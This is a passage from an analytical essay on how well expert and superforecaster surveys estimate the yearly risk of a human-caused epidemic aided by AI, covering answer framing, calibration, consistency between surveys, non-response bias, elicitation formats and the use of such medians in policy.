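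An effect of that size is very unlikely among specialists. Applied to the 2025 survey, it would turn 0.3% into about four in a billion, far below Righetti's figure of one in a million for being struck by lightning in a year. Biosecurity experts have usually thought about the risk before, and superforecasters are used to converting between formats. Some respondents also gave very low percentages without any help. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

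Righetti's reviewers came closest to using both formats. Their instructions listed eight reference probabilities as odds, most with the equivalent percentage. These ranged from a 1 in 20 yearly chance of a natural pandemic that kills 100,000 people to events with a one in a million chance. The reviewers gave a pooled baseline of 0.1%, or one in a thousand, which is lower than the survey's 0.3% but far above one in a million. They were also reading a draft that argued for 0.15%, so the list may have had little effect on their estimate.

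Framing can also affect the timing questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI specialists for the year by which an event had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and others for the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. Both versions should give points on the same probability curve, but the answers differed on every forecasting question, and the researchers averaged the two versions. If the experts in the 2025 survey had been asked for the chance that AI would reach the stated capabilities by 2026, they might have given more weight to an early date. That would also change how much AI progress their baseline should be taken to include.

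A format that discourages very small numbers would distort the ratios more than the percentage-point increases. For example, a respondent might believe the baseline risk is 0.01% and the risk under an AI condition is 1%. If they write 0.2% for the baseline because 0.01% feels awkward, the ratio falls from 100 to 5, but the increase falls only from 0.99 to 0.8 percentage points.

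## What agreement and disagreement say about calibration

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 0.3% likely happen about three times in a thousand. Nobody will observe a thousand comparable years, so outcomes can barely show whether the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, 1.5% or some other figure. Researchers can check whether forecasters' answers are consistent and how they did on questions with known results. These checks have found problems, but they can't show how far the estimates are from the truth.

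### What quiet years can show

Suppose the risk is the same every year and is either 0.3% or 1.5%, the experts' two medians in the 2025 survey. For each rate, the table gives the probability of a run of years with no epidemic. The last column is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which such a run should multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate.

| Years without an epidemic | Probability at 0.3% a year | Probability at 1.5% a year | Likelihood ratio |
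|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 86% | 1.13 |
| 50 | 86% | 47% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 74% | 22% | 3.4 |
| 190 | 57% | 6% | 10 |

Someone who initially thinks the two rates are equally likely should be 53% confident in the lower one after ten years without an epidemic. It would take about 190 such years to reach a likelihood ratio of ten, which is still only moderately strong evidence. Even if the lower rate is correct, there is a 43% chance of an epidemic within that time.

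A single human-caused epidemic would be more informative, because it is five times as likely in any given year at the higher rate, but people would have to agree that humans had caused it. The origin of Covid-19 is still in dispute, and forecasts of human-caused epidemics usually include laboratory accidents. A decade that includes Covid-19 favours the higher rate by about 4.5 to one if the virus came from a laboratory, and the lower rate by 1.13 to one if it came from animals. This disagreement, which has nothing to do with AI, affects the comparison more than a century of quiet years would.

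Formal scoring also does little to distinguish between low forecasts of a rare event. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In a year without an epidemic, a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5% scores 0.000225. On an ordinary question about something that does happen, a forecaster who says 70% instead of 60% improves their score by 0.07. It would take about 320 years without an epidemic for the 0.3% forecast to gain that much on the 1.5% forecast. A forecaster's overall score therefore depends almost entirely on the ordinary questions.

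It is even harder to test whether the survey's baseline of 0.3% or the 0.15% from Righetti's model of lone attackers is more accurate. The two figures cover different events, but even if they covered the same ones, it would take about 1,500 years without an epidemic to favour the lower figure by ten to one, and a single epidemic would favour the higher one by only two to one. The gap therefore does not show which figure is miscalibrated, and agreement would not show that either was right. If the true risk were 0.03%, both figures would be far too high, but a decade without an epidemic would be almost as likely under either of them as under the true risk.

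For more extreme events, agreement between estimates can be weak evidence that they are accurate. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, a paper on catastrophic risks, cites the 2008 conference survey's 2% chance of extinction through an engineered pandemic alongside an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at 3% over the next hundred years, counting permanent damage to humanity's potential as well as extinction. But Ord worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which had held the conference. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were outside that intellectual circle, put the chance of extinction at 0.01%, and the similarity of the two higher estimates is weak evidence against theirs.

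Outcomes are more useful for testing very high forecasts. If the risk is 10% a year, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is only 35%. Such a decade is almost three times as likely if the risk is 0.3% a year. The decade after Lugar's 2005 survey was also evidence against its highest answers. This matters when using the mean of a group's answers, because the highest answers contribute most of it.

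Unlike a survey respondent's overall estimate of 0.3%, a model also has separate inputs, and some are easier to check because they describe events that happen more often than a catastrophe. Righetti's baseline rates imply about 2.6 serious attempts a year to make an epidemic weapon. A government that could detect nearly all such attempts would soon know if the true number was a tenth of that. Most attempts may never become public, so a low public count could mean that attempts are rare or that attackers are good at hiding. But intelligence agencies could still narrow the range.

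Another approach is to pool forecasts of many different rare events. If a group gives 0.3% to each of 1,000 unrelated events and three of them happen, the result favours a true rate of 0.3% over 1.5% by more than a thousand to one. Such a test could show that the group handles small probabilities well in general, but it would be weaker evidence about its forecasts of epidemics, because someone could forecast bank failures and earthquakes very well and still misjudge how many people want to start an outbreak.

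Forecasts about an epidemic already under way are much easier to score. In *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, researchers interviewed 15 experts, most of them from the World Health Organization or the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Each month, eight to ten of them estimated the chance that reported cases in each of 4 to 11 health zones would exceed two, six and 20, which produced between 12 and 33 yes-or-no outcomes a month. Within a few months, the results showed that the experts had picked out the zone at highest risk in December, but that their accuracy varied between months and places.

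### Whether the two surveys fit together

Coherence is easier to test than accuracy because testing it doesn't require waiting for an epidemic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the experts' median risk estimates were 0.3% unconditionally and 1.5% if AI matches the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) by early 2026. A consistent forecaster who gave both answers could think AI at most 20% likely to match the team by then. That limit assumes no risk at all if AI falls short, which is implausible. If the risk in that case is 0.2%, the forecaster must think a match only about 8% likely, and if it is 0.25%, only 4%.

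The experts' medians pass this test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median respondent expected AI to reach the threshold after 2030, and a person with that view could easily think there was less than a 10% chance of it happening by early 2026. But the test can't show whether the forecasts are too high or too low, because someone who answered 3% and 15%, or 0.003% and 0.015%, would also pass.

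OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, and Parry and colleagues began the later survey, with a new group of forecasters, after August. If the earlier experts' conditional forecast had been a good guide to what people would think once AI passed the test, the new baseline should have been near 1.5%, but it was 0.3%. The laboratory trial can't explain the gap, because respondents gave the 0.3% figure before they knew the trial's results.

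The definition of the event is unlikely to be the reason, because both surveys asked about human-caused outbreaks in 2028 and used a threshold of 100,000 deaths.

The different mix of respondents explains part of the gap. The 1.5% came from experts only, while 30 of the 77 people in the later survey were superforecasters. The institute described the superforecasters' results in 2025 as similar to the experts', but their median rose only from 0.38% to 0.7% under the VCT condition. A forecaster could consistently give both of those answers while thinking the condition up to 54% likely, so they are much easier to reconcile with a later figure of 0.3% than the experts' answers are.

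But the mix can't explain all of it. Three-quarters of the answers in the later survey were 1% or lower, so at most 19 people gave higher ones. Even if all 19 were among the survey's 47 biosecurity experts and virologists, the other 28 gave 1% or less, so the median for these specialists was no higher than 1% and probably well below it. They may have been less worried to begin with, perhaps because more than a third of them were virologists rather than biosecurity specialists.

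Respondents may also have expected safeguards to keep the risk down. The earlier experts thought that if half of non-experts could make influenza, closed models and mandatory screening of DNA orders would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. The same proportional cut would lower 1.5% only to about 0.5%, so even someone certain of equally strong protection by 2028 would not have reached 0.3% this way. Such protection was also far from certain in 2025, when DNA companies had no general legal duty to screen orders and anyone could download capable AI models. Weaker measures, such as AI companies' filters on their own products, could account for a smaller reduction.

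The most plausible remaining explanation is that the condition turned out to be less informative than the experts had assumed. A forecaster who gave the two medians and thought the condition 10% likely would have put the risk at about 0.17% if the condition was not met and 1.33 percentage points higher if it was. To stay at 0.3% now that AI has passed the test, that forecaster would have to think that passing adds only 0.13 points, a tenth as much. That is a large change of mind, though not an absurd one for people who had expected that only a far more powerful AI would match the virologists.

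Other research supports the idea that virology knowledge is a real obstacle, but only one of several. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them on biological tasks done at a computer. It concluded that AI can help people with limited training "perform at or above expert levels", and that expertise is therefore becoming less of a barrier to dangerous experiments. In the laboratory trial, AI made much less difference. The VCT result should have caused more alarm if knowledge were the main obstacle for attackers, but a forecaster who thinks manual skill, materials and the wish to do harm matter more could accept that result and hardly change their estimate.

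It is also possible that some respondents use a figure such as 0.3% to mean "very unlikely, but worth worrying about", and would have given it with or without the VCT result. Others may not have heard that AI had passed, or may not have thought of it when they answered. If so, the experts' 1.5% was a sincere answer to a hypothetical question but a poor prediction of how anyone would respond to the actual result.

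Parry and colleagues' own survey contains a smaller inconsistency. An unconditional forecast should be an average of the conditional ones, but the median risk was 0.2% with no assumption about the result of a repeat trial and at least 0.3% under each of the three assumed results. This gap is as large as the fall from 0.3% to 0.2% after the first trial, so it would be unwise to read much into that fall.

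Comparing medians from two groups cannot show which explanation is right. The institute could instead ask each respondent for four numbers: the unconditional risk, the chance that the condition is met, the risk if it is met, and the risk if it is not. Any three determine the fourth, so each person's answers can be checked for consistency. If the condition is later met, surveying the same people again would show whether they revised their estimates as they had said they would.

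### Questions with known answers

Forecasters have so far erred in opposite directions, so readers cannot correct for a consistent bias. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected AI to take years longer to pass the VCT than it did, while those in the later survey expected AI to help laboratory novices much more than it did. Faster progress would imply a higher risk and less practical help would imply a lower one, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

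The 2022 tournament is a broader test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects that include AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology. The largest errors it describes for AI were in forecasts of four measures of progress. The percentages are the probabilities each group gave to the results AI achieved.

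| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

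The superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI, better than them on climate technology, and best of all the groups on the laboratory trial. All three results could come from superforecasters' tendency to expect less change, which helps their accuracy when a technology disappoints and hurts it when the technology advances quickly. So their success on the trial doesn't show that they understood laboratory work better than the virologists did. Nor does it show which group to trust on epidemics, because that depends on whether AI's effect on biological attacks will resemble AI's rapid progress on mathematics or the slow progress of carbon capture.

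Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of tournament participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that is not statistically significant. Participants did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that these rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no change will score very well on such questions until one of the events occurs.

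Accuracy on these short-run questions did not predict people's estimates of long-run risk, which is the result that matters most for epidemics. The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their forecasts of various dangers by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the best short-run forecasters had clearly been the most or least worried, that would have been a reason to move towards their view.

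The lack of a correlation doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant to long-run forecasting. With at most 169 participants, a correlation of 0.2 or more would probably have been detected, but luck has a large effect on scores over 38 questions, which makes any correlation with true skill look weaker. Many of the questions also had little in common with forecasting an epidemic. In the later survey, the people who best predicted the laboratory trial gave outbreak forecasts only slightly below the full group's, which is weak evidence of the same pattern.

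These forecasters probably lack feedback most, because nobody gets regular practice at predicting epidemics that happen less than once a century. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, a study of predictions about Covid-19, notes that overconfidence depends on how often people find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out constantly and are particularly well calibrated. Members of the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified the first superforecasters, also became very well calibrated, with training, teamwork and questions that resolved within a reasonable time. Practice can even make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, since one group of experienced forecasters appears to have beaten infectious disease modellers on several Covid-19 questions.

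Karger and colleagues use the lack of feedback to explain why months of debate in the tournament changed so few minds. If participants had weighed the evidence impartially, their forecasts should have moved closer together. The researchers find the lack of movement less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. Consistent with this, participants who were strongly concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The explanation could also apply to sceptics, since someone who forecasts 0.001% is just as unlikely to be embarrassed.

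The tournament's next set of questions can be scored in 2030. For one of them, both superforecasters and experts expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by then. The result will provide some evidence of how well they understand outbreaks in general, but very little about how well they understand deliberate ones.

#### What averaging can fix

Combining forecasts does improve accuracy, which is a good reason to use a group's median rather than one expert's opinion. The tournament participants' median answer was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the rule that extends current trends.

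Averaging experts' answers cancels out independent errors, but it can't remove an error they all share. It also works badly when a few errors are enormous. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' errors in a large set of forecasts appeared to be "very fat tailed", meaning huge misses are far more common than in a bell curve. His simulations show that averages of such numbers may never settle on a stable value, however many experts are included. Averages of probabilities do eventually settle, because probabilities can't exceed 100%, but 46 answers may be too few. If one of 46 experts says 50%, that answer adds 1.1 percentage points to the mean, more than three times the 2025 survey's median baseline.

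The median avoids this problem, but it throws away important information if the few people who gave the highest answers know something the others don't.

### Who agreed to answer

The institute invited about 1,500 experts to the 2025 survey and told them to expect five to 15 hours of work. Only 46 finished it, about 3%. A long survey may well produce more careful answers, but people who spend that much time on a study of AI and bioweapons probably find the subject more important than their colleagues do.

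Even a modest difference in willingness to take part could have a large effect on the median. Suppose that 30% of the invited experts put the yearly risk above 0.3%, and that they are twice as likely to take part as the rest. They would make up 46% of the respondents. If they were three times as likely, they would make up 56%, and the survey's median would be above 0.3% although most of the invited experts thought the risk was lower. With a response rate of 3%, a three-fold difference could mean that 6% of the experts with higher estimates and 2% of the rest took part, which seems quite possible.

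Non-response could also make the estimate too low. People who work on classified threats may be unable to take part, and some of the most worried experts may avoid discussing attack methods with strangers. The institute could learn more by asking a random sample of those who declined two or three short questions, and paying them enough that most would reply.

Selection probably distorts the baseline more than it distorts the estimated effect of AI, because a person's general level of worry affects both of their answers. It can still distort the estimated effect if people volunteer because they fear AI in particular, since they may give an ordinary baseline and a high conditional forecast. Recruiting virologists at random from university departments would reduce this bias, but most of them know little about terrorism or the pace of AI progress.

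### Asking for very small probabilities

The public's 2022 estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of 750,000 when researchers changed the examples and the answer format. Smaller studies of more ordinary risks suggest that changing the format alone has a much smaller effect. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, people judged the chance of an avalanche either as a percentage or as a number of slopes or days out of 100. The "out of 100" format produced lower averages in some cases. The researchers suggest that people start from a single avalanche and spread it over the 100 slopes or days. Asking about slopes rather than days made no significant difference.

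Participants gave those answers on a slider that accepted only whole numbers. That is fine for avalanches, where the median answers ran from 5% to 90%. But on the same slider, someone who believed a risk was 0.3% would have to answer either 0% or 1%, which is more than three times too high.

A logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the probability by the same amount, gives small values more room. But *How People Understand Risk Matrices* describes earlier research in which even experts misread such scales, and people had particular trouble with negative exponents such as 10⁻⁴. The paper suggests labelling equal steps with numbers that grow by a constant factor, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, instead of 1 to 5. A survey about epidemics might then offer the options one in 100,000, one in 20,000, one in 4,000, one in 800 and one in 160. The end points would still influence people's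 answers, because the middle option tends to look like the sensible one.

Comparisons avoid some of these problems. A researcher can ask whether an epidemic in 2028 is more or less likely than drawing a red ball from an urn of 1,000 balls, three of them red, and then change the number of red balls until the respondent can't say which is more likely. This takes longer than typing a number, but it makes people think about what 0.3% means. Starting some respondents with one red ball and others with 30 would also show how much the first comparison influences the answer.

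None of these methods gives people a reason to be accurate when the outcome may never come. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), co-written by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, proposes reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' judgements. If everyone expects the others to think carefully, the best strategy should be to think carefully too. Scores are available immediately and can show how well people understand views they don't share. In the tournament, for example, Karger and colleagues found that the participants most concerned about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

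However, reciprocal scoring rewards agreement. A forecaster who believes the risk is 0.03%, but knows that similar groups tend to say 0.3%, will score best by predicting 0.3%. The method may encourage effort and expose misunderstandings, but it can't detect a mistake that the whole group makes.

### Using the medians in policy

Despite these problems, governments and AI companies have to decide how much to spend on safeguards, and without a survey they often rely on one official's unstated guess. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy's study of the costs and benefits of scientific research, compares those benefits with the danger from new biological technology, which requires a figure for the danger. He treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" and writes that they are "probably the best that currently exist in the world", because many people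 with good records had taken part, had heard from specialists and had an incentive to do well.

The tournament's scoring weakens the argument from good records, because those records turned out to be little help in judging who is right about long-run risk. Clancy may be correct that nothing better exists, but the best available estimate could still be wrong by a factor of ten.

Numbers also make disagreements easier to discuss. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, argues that policy debates on complicated subjects like this one are much harder without a reference set of probabilities. Two officials who both call an attack "unlikely" may find, once they give numbers, that one means 1% and the other 0.001%, which is useful to know even if both are wrong.

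For some decisions, a tenfold error in a forecast doesn't matter. A measure that lowers the yearly risk of an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 100 expected lives a year, worth $875 million at the US figure of $8.75 million per life. If the forecasters' estimate of the reduction is ten times too high, the benefit is still about $88 million, and if it is ten times too low, the benefit is almost $9 billion. If the measure costs $20 million a year, it is worth having in all three cases. If it costs $2 billion, the decision depends on how accurate the estimate is, which nobody can check.

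Comparisons between safeguards are also more reliable than absolute risk levels. A respondent who overstates every risk by the same factor will still be right about the proportion that a safeguard removes. In the influenza scenario, safeguards cut the median risk estimate by about two-thirds, and that proportion would be the same if every answer were ten times too high. This argument fails if people exaggerate small risks more than large ones, but the comparisons would still give some basis for choosing between two safeguards that the same respondents have considered.

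The medians are least suitable as a trigger for action. Suppose a rule restricted the release of new AI models once experts put the yearly risk of a large epidemic above 1%. Judging by the 2025 forecast of 1.5%, AI's success on the VCT would probably have triggered the rule. The later survey, taken after that success, had a median of 0.3%, which would not have triggered it. The outcome would depend on which group the regulator asked and when. Experts with strong views about AI would also have a reason to skew their forecasts if they knew their answers could block a product, and events in their lifetimes would be unlikely to reveal that they had done so.
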